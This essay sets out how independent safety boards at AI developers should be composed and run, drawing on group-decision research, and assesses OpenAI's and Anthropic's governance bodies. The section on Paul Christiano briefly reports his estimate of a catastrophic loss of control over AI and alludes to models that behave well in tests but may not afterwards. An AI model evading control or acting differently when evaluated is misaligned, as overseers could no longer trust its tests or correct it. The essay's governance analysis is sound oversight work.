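| Member | Reasons to release | Reasons to delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security expert | 4 | 3 (1 from the summary, 2 of her own) |
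| Employees' member | 4 | 3 (1 from the summary, 2 of her own) |
| Nurse | 4 | 3 (1 from the summary, 2 of her own) |
| All three together | The same 4 | 7 |

A quick vote would be 3–0 for release, although the members together know seven reasons to delay and only four to release. They don't need to share everything. If the nurse hears the security expert's two reasons, she will know five reasons to delay and four to release.

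### Why discussion often fails

Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while his two rivals each had four of each. In some groups, every student read all the points about every candidate. In the others, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and no two students read the same two. The researchers warned the students that other members might have information they lacked.

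Candidate A won in 83% of the groups with full information but only 18% of the other groups. Discussion often increased support for the wrong candidate. In the version that favoured candidate B, 61% of students preferred B before discussion and 75% preferred him afterwards.

Groups are more likely to discuss facts that everybody knows, partly because more people can bring them up. If each member of a board of seven has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact they all know has a 92% chance of coming up. A fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance, and adding members who don't know it won't raise that. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so they leave out facts that count against it.

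Paying people to choose well doesn't solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best candidate and told them how much each characteristic was worth, but their groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. The main cause was faulty memory, since nobody else can correct a member who misremembers a fact that only she has read. Stasser and Titus had also collected the candidate descriptions before the discussion, so their groups had to rely on memory too. A safety board can avoid this problem by letting members keep their documents in front of them.

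Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles from 25 years of research. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) reports their finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. According to *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021), the same analysis found that groups that mentioned more of their private facts made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56. The share of the discussion spent on private facts had a weaker correlation with decision quality, at 0.25. A board should therefore make sure that every private fact comes up at least once. Talking for longer may not achieve this, because in another analysis, of 72 studies, groups that talked more tended to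 share less of their private information, The Psychologist reports.

Some groups do solve these problems, as 23 of 44 did in the experiment by Sharika and colleagues. But sharing every fact may not be enough, because people give more weight to facts that support their first preference. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if they shared everything.

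### The lone worker or safety expert

In 25 of Stasser and Titus's groups, three members began by favouring one candidate and the fourth favoured another, who never won. The fourth member was not always right, since some of these groups had full information. But seven groups with divided information chose the best candidate, and all seven began with at least two members who supported him.

This problem could arise on a safety board with one member elected by employees. Suppose an engineer tells that member about a failed test that management left out of its summary. If the member first mentions the test in the meeting, her colleagues have to weigh one unfamiliar report against a summary they have all read. She is more likely to persuade them if she sends the test record to the board's security expert two days earlier, so that two members can explain why it matters. For the same reason, at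 least two members should receive confidential reports from staff.

*Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) bears on whether every minority group needs two seats. In the study, 135 groups of three chose between four candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the right answer. Groups that disagreed at the start did better, even when nobody began with the right answer, and better still when somebody did. Groups with one dissenter did as well as groups whose three members all preferred different candidates.

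Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help too, but found no benefit. The later experiment deserves more weight because it was designed to study disagreement, but the conflicting results are a reason for caution. One dissenter may be enough to make a board look harder at the evidence, but a member who has to convince everyone of an unfamiliar fact probably needs an ally. The ally can come from another group if she has seen the same documents. A second seat for the same group is most useful when colleagues could easily dismiss one person's experience, as with public members.

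### Remedies for silence and conformity

Having members write down their judgments before they meet, a common suggestion, is not enough on its own. Stasser and Titus's students privately recorded their preferences and listed what they remembered before meeting, and most groups whose information was divided among members still chose badly. What members tell each other first seems to matter more. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 61% of participants solved the problem when they did not know the others' preferences, compared with 28% when they did. In face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded when they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% when they started with preferences.

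Two days before a meeting, each member of a safety board should send its secretary a private judgment and a list of facts that the others may not have. The secretary circulates the facts immediately and keeps the judgments sealed until after the discussion. Preparing the list should itself help, because people mention more of what only they know if asked to recall it beforehand, according to PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*.

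If the chair speaks last, the other members give their answers before hearing which one she wants. The closest evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose advisory committees used to vote one member at a time and now vote simultaneously. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimate that about half the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way. About 9% of the votes cast in sequence actually went against the voter's own assessment for this reason.

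However, *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, which examined an FDA panel on devices for the heart and circulation, found that members who spoke later were more often in the minority. If members simply copied earlier speakers, later speakers would be in the minority less often. Speaking order apparently matters, but it is less clear how, and neither study tested a chair who speaks last. Having the chair speak last takes no extra effort, so a board may as well do it and have everyone vote at once.

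Assigning someone to play devil's advocate is less useful than it sounds. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared assigned dissent with real dissent. Participants had to decide how much compensation to award in a case, and they read arguments that they believed came from other people but that the researchers had written. One supposed colleague made the same arguments against the rest in both versions, either because he believed them or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. Nemeth found that people who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their own view. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she also argued that a real challenger frees others to disagree even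 if the challenger is wrong.

Her experiment measured people's thoughts, and the evidence on decisions is mixed. Nicholson and colleagues describe one study in which assigned advocates brought out more private information but did not improve the groups' decisions. In another, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal friction. If a safety board is unanimous about a release, it could invite the employee or outside tester who most strongly opposes it, and assign a devil's advocate only if it can't find a real opponent.

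Software can also do part of a chair's job. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task in an online chat. In two thirds of the groups, a language model that had not been given the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. All three members chose correctly in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of groups without the model.

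This is a large improvement, but the experiment can't show which of the three interventions produced it or whether a competent human chair would do as well. A group succeeded only if all three members chose correctly, so part of the gain could have come from the groups with the model agreeing more often. A safety board that tries this should not use a model from the company it oversees, since the transcript would contain the board's private doubts about the company.

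Nicholson and colleagues report that neither changing the group's size nor making members answer to an outside audience improved decisions. Early experiments suggested that people share more information after they imagine how a past event could have turned out differently, but later work found that this may make group decisions worse. Nicholson and colleagues had better results when groups imagined that their own decision had failed and explained why. Making clear who knows what and ranking all the options before choosing one also helped in earlier studies.

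In most of these experiments, strangers talk briefly about a problem with a known answer, and between them they hold every fact they need. A safety board has weeks to prepare and can demand another test, but the fact it needs may be in a file that no member has seen. PsyBlog reports similar failures among doctors, so experience doesn't remove the problem. It may help if members know each other. In Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale's *Group composition and decision making*, groups of strangers were best at identifying a crime suspect when everyone had the same clues, but groups with members who knew each other did better when the clues were divided.

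### Is there such a thing as a smart group?

Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) suggested that some groups, like some people, are good at many different tasks. They gave a range of problems to 699 people in groups of two to five and found that a single factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for about 43% of the variation in the groups' scores. Collective intelligence was only weakly related to members' own intelligence. It was higher in groups that included more women and in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and shared speaking turns more equally.

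Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) failed to reproduce much of this in three studies with 312 people. Members' intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and neither taking equal turns speaking nor having more women improved a group's performance. Other researchers later pooled data on 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between collective intelligence and performance on further tasks, which means it accounted for about 7% of the variation in that performance. In the studies that measured members' intelligence, the group's average hardly predicted performance on those tasks either.

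A developer shouldn't choose members by their scores on a test of reading emotions. Giving everyone a turn to speak is still sensible, because a member who never speaks can't share a fact that only they know, but that reason comes from the research on hidden profiles.

### Access, advisers and time

Members can share only what they have been able to find out, so each should have the right to question the people who run the tests and read the original results without asking an executive first. The secretary should keep a list of requests and refusals, and the board should see it at every meeting. If a member has asked three times for the results of a security test without receiving them, her colleagues should know that before they vote.

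The board also needs a budget that management can't cut during the year and that covers its own lawyer, a technical adviser and at least one outside test before each major release. Otherwise the executive who wants the release also decides whether the board can pay for the advice and testing it needs to question it.

Executives should attend meetings to answer questions, then leave before members say what they think. Every meeting should include time without them, even when nobody has a complaint, because if members have to ask for a private session, the chief executive will know that something is wrong. The board should also meet the head of testing without her manager.

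A 200-page report takes about ten hours to read at three minutes a page. If a member also spends six hours questioning staff and advisers and four hours in the meeting, each release takes 20 hours. Eight releases a year would take 160 hours, or about 20 working days, before any emergencies. A candidate who can offer only four afternoons a year should not get a seat.

### Terms, removal and recusal

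Replacing most of a board every year would be a mistake, because members who know each other may be better at sharing facts that only one of them knows. But members can grow too comfortable with executives they see every month. Staggered four-year terms, renewable once, are a reasonable compromise.

A Delaware board can't dismiss a director, but it can usually take her off a committee, which may be enough to silence her. The developer's charter should allow removal from the safety committee only for listed reasons, such as missing several meetings or breaking confidentiality, and only by a vote of two thirds of the other independent members. The company should publish the reason. The same rule should apply when the company declines to reappoint a member who wants to stay, since otherwise an executive can wait for a critic's term to end.

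Recusal means that a member with a conflict of interest takes no part in a decision. Evidence from FDA committees on how such conflicts affect votes is mixed. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that, under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, members with financial ties to drug companies were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but under a broader definition they were less likely to. Differences in expertise explained votes better than financial ties did. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) points out that the members with industry ties may also be the most knowledgeable.

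A safety board member with a conflict of interest has to leave the room, but she can answer factual questions first so that the board can use some of what she knows. The other independent members should decide whether she has a conflict, because executives could use recusal to exclude a critic if the decision were theirs.

### Quorum arithmetic for an urgent decision

A quorum is the number of members who must take part before a board can act. Suppose each member is reachable in time and free of conflicts 80% of the time, independently of the others. Adding up the combinations as for Condorcet's theorem, a board of three can assemble at least two members 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. For other boards the figures are:

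| Seats | Members needed | Able to act | Able to act with one seat vacant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 64% | Never |
| 3 | 2 | 90% | 64% |
| 5 | 3 | 94% | 82% |
| 7 | 4 | 97% | 90% |

Adding a third member makes the biggest difference, reducing how often the board fails to assemble from 36% of the time to 10%. A committee of two, such as Anthropic's, can't act if one member resigns and the rules require both. If either could act alone, the committee could act 96% of the time, but nobody would check that member's judgment. A better solution is to name an alternate for each seat. If the alternates are also available 80% of the time, each seat is covered 96% of the time and both seats 92% of the time.

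Members' absences are correlated because they take the same holidays, attend the same conferences and may have the same conflict of interest. If each member's availability drops to 40% in the last week of December, a board of seven can assemble four members only 29% of the time, while a board of three can assemble two 35% of the time. A larger board is easier to assemble only when each member is more likely than not to be available, so it still needs somebody on call.

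On a seven-member board, the developer should require four votes in favour to approve a release, however many members attend. If a quorum of four could decide by a majority of those present, three people could approve it. The requirement should stay at four when a seat is vacant or a member is recused, so that the developer can't make approval easier by leaving a critic's seat empty. The developer should also fill vacancies within 60 days, from a list of candidates the board has already checked.

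### When the board cannot decide

The rules have to specify whether work stops or continues when the board lacks a quorum. If work continues by default, an executive gains from calling a vote while members are away. Stopping by default gives the company a reason to fill seats and find alternates. It also lets members block a decision by staying away, but on a full board of seven it takes four absences to prevent a quorum, and those four members could have blocked the release by voting against it.

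The default should depend on what the company wants to do:

| Situation | If there is no quorum |
| --- | --- |
| A new model awaits release | The release waits |
| Somebody has halted a training run | The run stays halted |
| An approved run shows no sign of danger | The run continues within its existing limits |
| An approved run shows signs of danger | The member on call or the engineer on duty halts it |
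| A released model needs an urgent security fix | The company applies the fix and the board reviews it afterwards |

Stopping everything would be simpler, but it could leave a known security hole open while the company looks for a fourth member. The exception for fixes should cover only changes that restrict what a model can do or who can use it. Otherwise an executive could describe a new release as a fix.

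Ties need a rule even on a board with an odd number of seats, because one recusal leaves six of seven members. If each of those six votes were a coin toss, the board would tie 31% of the time. A release requires four votes, so a 3–3 tie delays it. The chair should not have a second vote to break ties, because that would let the board approve a release that half the voting members opposed. A tie over restarting a halted run should leave it halted until the board has new evidence, such as a test that shows the fault is gone.

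## Judging existing boards: OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders can usually find out who sits on a safety board, who can remove its members and what it has the power to stop, though they can't watch it at work. The table covers seven questions about three bodies: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. Every entry has a date because these bodies change quickly.

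| Question | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many seats have members? | Four (November 2025), then one more expert (September 2026) | Two (October 2026) | Apparently all five (October 2026) |
| Who can judge the tests? | A machine learning professor (November 2025) and an alignment researcher (September 2026) | Neither member has a background in AI research (October 2026) | A physicist, but no AI safety researcher (October 2026) |
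| What outside ties do members have? | The chair co-founded a firm that tests AI models (November 2025) | One member proposed to buy $3 million of Anthropic's shares (November 2026) | No financial stake in Anthropic (October 2026) |
| Who appoints them? | The OpenAI Foundation's board (October 2025) | Anthropic's board (October 2026) | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic (January 2026) |
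| Did workers, users or the public elect anyone? | No (November 2025) | No (October 2026) | No (October 2026) |
| What can they stop? | Any release (October 2025) | Whatever the full board lets them stop (October 2026) | No release directly, but they can replace directors (October 2026) |
| What can they see? | The chair and the newest member observe the company's board (September 2026) | Company records, as directors (October 2026) | Advance notice of certain major decisions (October 2026) |

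A board can do well on all seven questions and still lose a dispute with its company. OpenAI's board had the strongest power any board has, which is to dismiss the chief executive. It used that power in November 2023, but the decision lasted five days.

### How OpenAI's directors lost in 2023

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, an investor, left to avoid conflicts with his stakes in other AI companies. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, left at about the same time, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left to run for president. The remaining members apparently could not agree on replacements.

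That left six directors. Three worked for OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Four votes are a majority of six but not of nine, so if the three earlier directors had stayed, at least one of them would have had to agree. The empty seats made it easier to dismiss Altman, but they don't explain why he came back.

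Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, but it had no seat on the board and heard about the decision only minutes before the public did. By 20 November it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. Almost all the staff threatened to accept, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his vote. Altman was back as chief executive by 22 November. Of the four who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him on the board.

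### Whether size or inexperience was to blame

The board's size is the weaker explanation. Its six members were within Lipton and Lorsch's limit of ten, though fewer than the eight or nine they preferred. A larger board would have found it harder to dismiss Altman and no easier to prevent his return. The board also had technical knowledge, because Sutskever was one of the world's best-known AI researchers.

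The criticism that the directors were inexperienced has more merit. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board found that the old directors had acted within their authority, but had rushed, had not fully investigated their concerns, had given Altman no chance to respond and had not warned the people whose support they would need. Employees complained in their letter that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations. Directors who had dismissed a chief executive before would probably have prepared a fuller explanation and a successor who was sure to stay, whereas OpenAI had two interim chief executives in three days.

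But better preparation would not have changed what Microsoft could do. When an ordinary company dismisses its chief executive, its staff can't all move to the same new employer within a week on the same pay. OpenAI's staff could, because Microsoft had the money, the computers and rights to much of OpenAI's technology. The staff also stood to lose a share sale if the company fell apart. If the board had fully explained its decision, perhaps 400 people would have signed the letter instead of 700, but losing 400 would still have crippled the company.

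The power of investors and staff therefore seems the main reason for the reversal, while the directors' inexperience helps explain its speed. This is a judgment about what is more plausible, since we can't test what would have happened with a different board. It suggests an eighth question for the checklist: if the board uses its power, who can make it back down? A veto over a release is less likely to be reversed under pressure than the dismissal of a chief executive, because employees might object to a three-month delay but few would resign over it.

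### OpenAI's two boards

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group. It also received about 26% of the company's shares. On questions of safety or security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation, which lets directors balance the two.

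Under these agreements, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to fix a problem before releasing a model, or stop the release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee has the clearest power over releases of the three bodies in the table.

The weak point in OpenAI's structure is that the two boards have mostly the same members. In late 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If those seven approve an aggressive launch schedule for the company, they are unlikely to overrule themselves at the Foundation. The eighth, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the safety committee and only observes the company's board. Later appointments have changed the count, but anyone judging the Foundation's independence should still start by comparing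 the two boards' members.

In November 2025, Kolter served on the committee with D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the National Security Agency. As a group, they were well suited to judging tests and computer security. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI models for weaknesses and has AI developers as customers. D'Angelo's company sells access to models from OpenAI and its rivals. Neither tie has to disqualify them, but Kolter should stay out of any decision on whether OpenAI hires Gray Swan.

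It is hard to tell how often the committee uses its veto. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee could publish the number of releases it delays each year without revealing anything about the models. If the total were still zero after four years and thirty releases, people might reasonably wonder whether the veto was real.

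### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, as TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a training method there that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government's centre for AI standards.

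Christiano is probably the best-qualified person on any of the three bodies to judge whether a model that behaves well in tests will keep doing so. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

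Christiano describes these figures as a statement of his beliefs, not the output of a precise model. They still help anyone judging the committee to interpret his later decisions. If he votes for a release, either he has seen evidence that made him less worried or he thinks a delay at OpenAI alone would not help much. The committee could ask him which it was. His expertise is relevant to how likely a disaster is, but not to how much of that risk a company may accept on other people's behalf.

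A committee that appoints someone as critical as Christiano can't be looking only for members who won't challenge the company. However, the other members can outvote him, and a company can benefit from a critic's reputation while ignoring his advice. Christiano writes that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. That is hard to do while the committee's decisions stay secret.

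His past work also creates conflicts of interest. The team that tested models at the Alignment Research Center became METR, an independent organisation that now tests models from OpenAI and other developers. If the committee has to choose between METR and another tester, he should tell the other members what a good test would look like, then leave the room. If he still has a financial interest in OpenAI from his time there, he should sell it, as any other expert member should.

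### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought being a public benefit corporation was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. The trust was meant to provide that accountability for decisions with consequences far beyond the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three.

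By October 2026 the board had seven seats. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out who elected each:

| Who elected them | Directors on 7 October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Holders of common shares | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president |
| Investors with preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi |
| The trust | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; one empty seat |

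The trust lost its majority on the board in May, when Jay Kreps, whom it had elected, resigned. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So if the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model that summer and the other three had voted to release it, he could have decided the matter. The trust was still entitled to elect a majority and could have restored it at any time by electing a fourth director, but more than four months after Kreps left, it had not done so.

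The rules changed when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Trading began on 19 November 2026, and Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic said in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator in October, that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors.

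The word "generally" seems to cover an important exception. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors by itself and the shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Head Topics expects the founders to control. The news site KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on this committee. Nasdaq, the exchange where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires such committees to be independent, but exempts companies that a single holder controls. The trust was created to check Anthropic's leaders, but its power over the board qualifies the company for this exemption, which allows Amodei, one of those leaders, to help choose directors.

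### What the founders and employees can vote on

Anthropic has five classes of shares, only one of which was for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share |
| N | Mostly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
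| T | The trust | Electing and removing the trust's directors |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |

The single class F share gives the founders a majority of the votes however many shares Anthropic sells. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of the seven can normally direct it. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders. If they can't agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the class A shareholders. Dario Amodei therefore can't control the company alone, unlike the founder in companies with one dominant founder.

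The founders also hold ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's own holding at 1.6% of the total vote, so if all seven agree, they have about 61%. The class F share can't be used to elect or remove the trust's directors, but it determines who fills the shareholders' three seats.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports Anthropic's reason for this arrangement, which is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, since they have stayed together for five years and left OpenAI partly over safety. A company that answered only to the stock market would also find it harder to delay a profitable model. But the arrangement protects the founders' judgment whether it is good or bad. Dario Amodei's holding was worth roughly $21 billion on 20 November, at the share price of $88.91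 given in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Even if he gives away 80% of his wealth, as the founders have promised to do, a 5% fall in the share price would reduce the value of what he keeps by about $200 million.

Anthropic's business partners mostly hold shares without votes, but suppliers can still put pressure on a company without voting. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, and its power came from its computers and its offer of jobs. Zinner reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to help finance it, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in the November sale. If a safety board halted a large training run, a supplier like Broadcom could lose money on both equipment and shares, and could press the executives to restart the run.

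### Whether the founders can overrule the trust

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. Anthropic had said that such a change would take a supermajority, but not how large. The trust would be fairly secure if the threshold were 85% of the votes, but at 60% a few large investors might have enough votes to make the change.

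loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation before the share sale. The certificate did allow the trust's share to become an ordinary one, but only if the trust agreed. He concluded that any way to abolish the trust had to be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) draws a clearer conclusion from the October filing: the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, the employees protect the trust because the founders can't weaken it alone, but they also give the founders a legal route to what OpenAI's staff achieved in 2023 by threatening to leave.

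Which of these matters more depends on how employees would vote. Many joined Anthropic because they care about safety, and they might defend the trust against an attempt to weaken it. But Gulf News reports that the share sale made thousands of employees millionaires. If the trust forced a long delay, employees who supported it would have to accept a loss on paper and side with five people most of them have never met against founders they work with.

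It would help if a vote to overrule the trust took effect only after six months. The founders could still correct a trust that had gone badly wrong, but they couldn't use the vote to win an argument about the next release. OpenAI's directors might have fared better if their opponents had needed six months instead of five days.

The founders' majority can also end. Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back the class F share without paying for it after a further 450 days, or about 18 months in total. The trust would keep its seats, and ordinary shareholders would fill the rest. According to KSL, directors would then serve three-year terms in three groups, which makes a hostile takeover slower. Without the founders' majority, the trust would be the strongest body at Anthropic, so it matters a good deal whether its members know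 enough about AI.

### Whether the trust can stop a release

Suppose the trustees learn in March that Anthropic plans to release a model in April, and they think it is dangerous. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They can advise the company, which may be enough if the founders respect them. If it isn't, they have to act through the board.

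The three directors the trustees elect need a fourth vote to stop the release. If the shareholders' three directors support the release, that vote has to come from the seventh director. If she sides with management, the trustees can't replace her without the nominating committee's consent. They could replace the three they elected, but those three already agree with them. So in a dispute between the trust and the founders, the trust's majority may depend on one director whom both sides had to accept.

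That isn't necessarily bad. A seventh director whom both sides trust could be the most useful person on the board, especially if she understands evaluations and has no reason to please either side. But it makes the trust a weaker safeguard than "elects a majority of the board" suggests, and an empty seventh seat would again split the board three to three. Anthropic could fix this by requiring four votes in favour of every release, with no tie-breaking vote for the chief executive.

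According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If Anthropic also had to notify the trustees before each major release, share the test results, and give them at least 30 days to respond, they would have time to use the powers they already have.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come when the public benefit is costly (quoted by Head Topics). So far the public record contains no case of the trust forcing a decision on Anthropic against its will. That could mean Anthropic has behaved well, the trustees have persuaded it in private, or they have not tried.

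### Trustees who know governance better than AI safety

The trust is supposed to combine expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health. CNA reports that Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined in October 2026. It says other members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. In January, Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court. With him, the trust would have its intended five members.

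These are impressive people, but none is known for research on AI safety. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". One of the first trustees, Paul Christiano, was known for such research. He left in 2024 to work for the US government, and his expertise is now available to OpenAI.

In the trust's defence, its main job is to choose directors, and trustees who can't read an evaluation report can still recognise that the board needs somebody who can. Stubbs has spent his career deciding whether measurements mean what they seem to mean, which is a large part of judging a test. Bernanke has run a committee that makes technical decisions under great public pressure. The trust may be better suited to choosing directors than a group of five alignment researchers would be.

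The trust's choices so far make the criticism harder to dismiss. In October 2026 the directors it had chosen were a media executive, a drug company executive and a former official with a background in corporate finance. Of the board's six directors, only Dario Amodei had worked as an AI researcher. When the board discusses whether a test was good enough, the person who knows most about it is therefore the one who runs the company. The trustees could change that by giving the next open seat to an independent expert on evaluations. They also need such an expert among themselves, or at least as a paid adviser, because people tend to choose candidates whose qualities they know how to judge.

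The trust is more independent than the OpenAI Foundation, because its trustees have no financial stake, while the Foundation owns about a quarter of the company it oversees. But the trustees choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic. They can easily become more alike over the years, and nobody outside the trust can replace a trustee who has grown too comfortable. If a few independent scientific or public interest organisations nominated candidates for one of the five places, at least one trustee would be someone whom neither the trustees nor the company had first proposed.

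### Anthropic's committee of two

KSL reports that the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. The committee seems the obvious body to take on the role that the White House Accord gives to an independent board committee. Both members come from outside the company, and the trust elected them.

Narasimhan trained as a doctor and runs a company that has to show regulators that its products are safe enough to sell. He will know how a trial can mislead, and that a side effect can be too rare to appear in a study of 2,000 people. Liddell was finance chief at both Microsoft and General Motors, so he should know how to question a report from management. These skills are useful on a safety committee, but neither man is an obvious choice for noticing that testers forgot to try a certain kind of attack.

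Time may be a bigger problem. Narasimhan would have to find about 160 hours a year, the earlier estimate for eight releases, while running one of the world's largest drug companies. With only two members, one absence could also stop the committee from acting.

Financial Express reports that Liddell was considering buying $3 million of Anthropic's shares in the public sale. If he did, a delay that cut the share price by 5% would cost him $150,000. That may mean little to him, but it is an odd incentive for one of the two people who oversee safety. A charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in up to $300 million of shares. He can't take that money back for himself, though he might care how much the fund has to give. It is better for a member of a safety committee to own no shares, even though directors often buy them to show that they believe in the company, and investors like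 it.

Anthropic should enlarge the committee to at least five members, including one expert in evaluations and one in computer security. If the board has too few seats for this, the company can ask its shareholders to add some, as long as the trust elects a majority of the new ones. The committee's charter should also let it stop a release, as OpenAI's committee can. Until Anthropic makes these changes, OpenAI has the better-qualified safety committee with the clearer veto, while Anthropic has the more independent body choosing directors, and a company with both would do better than either.

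### The other companies that signed the accord

Google, Meta and xAI have also promised independent committees under the accord. For these three, the first question is who can remove the members. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose sale of shares in June concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times. A director at any of these companies can meet every ordinary test of independence and still lose her seat at the next election because a controlling founder dislikes her questions.

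The Straits Times also reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue at its annual meetings. Those shareholders could never win a vote that Zuckerberg opposed. A safety committee at a company its founder controls needs at least a fixed term that the founder promises in writing not to cut short, and the right to publish its reasons if he breaks that promise.
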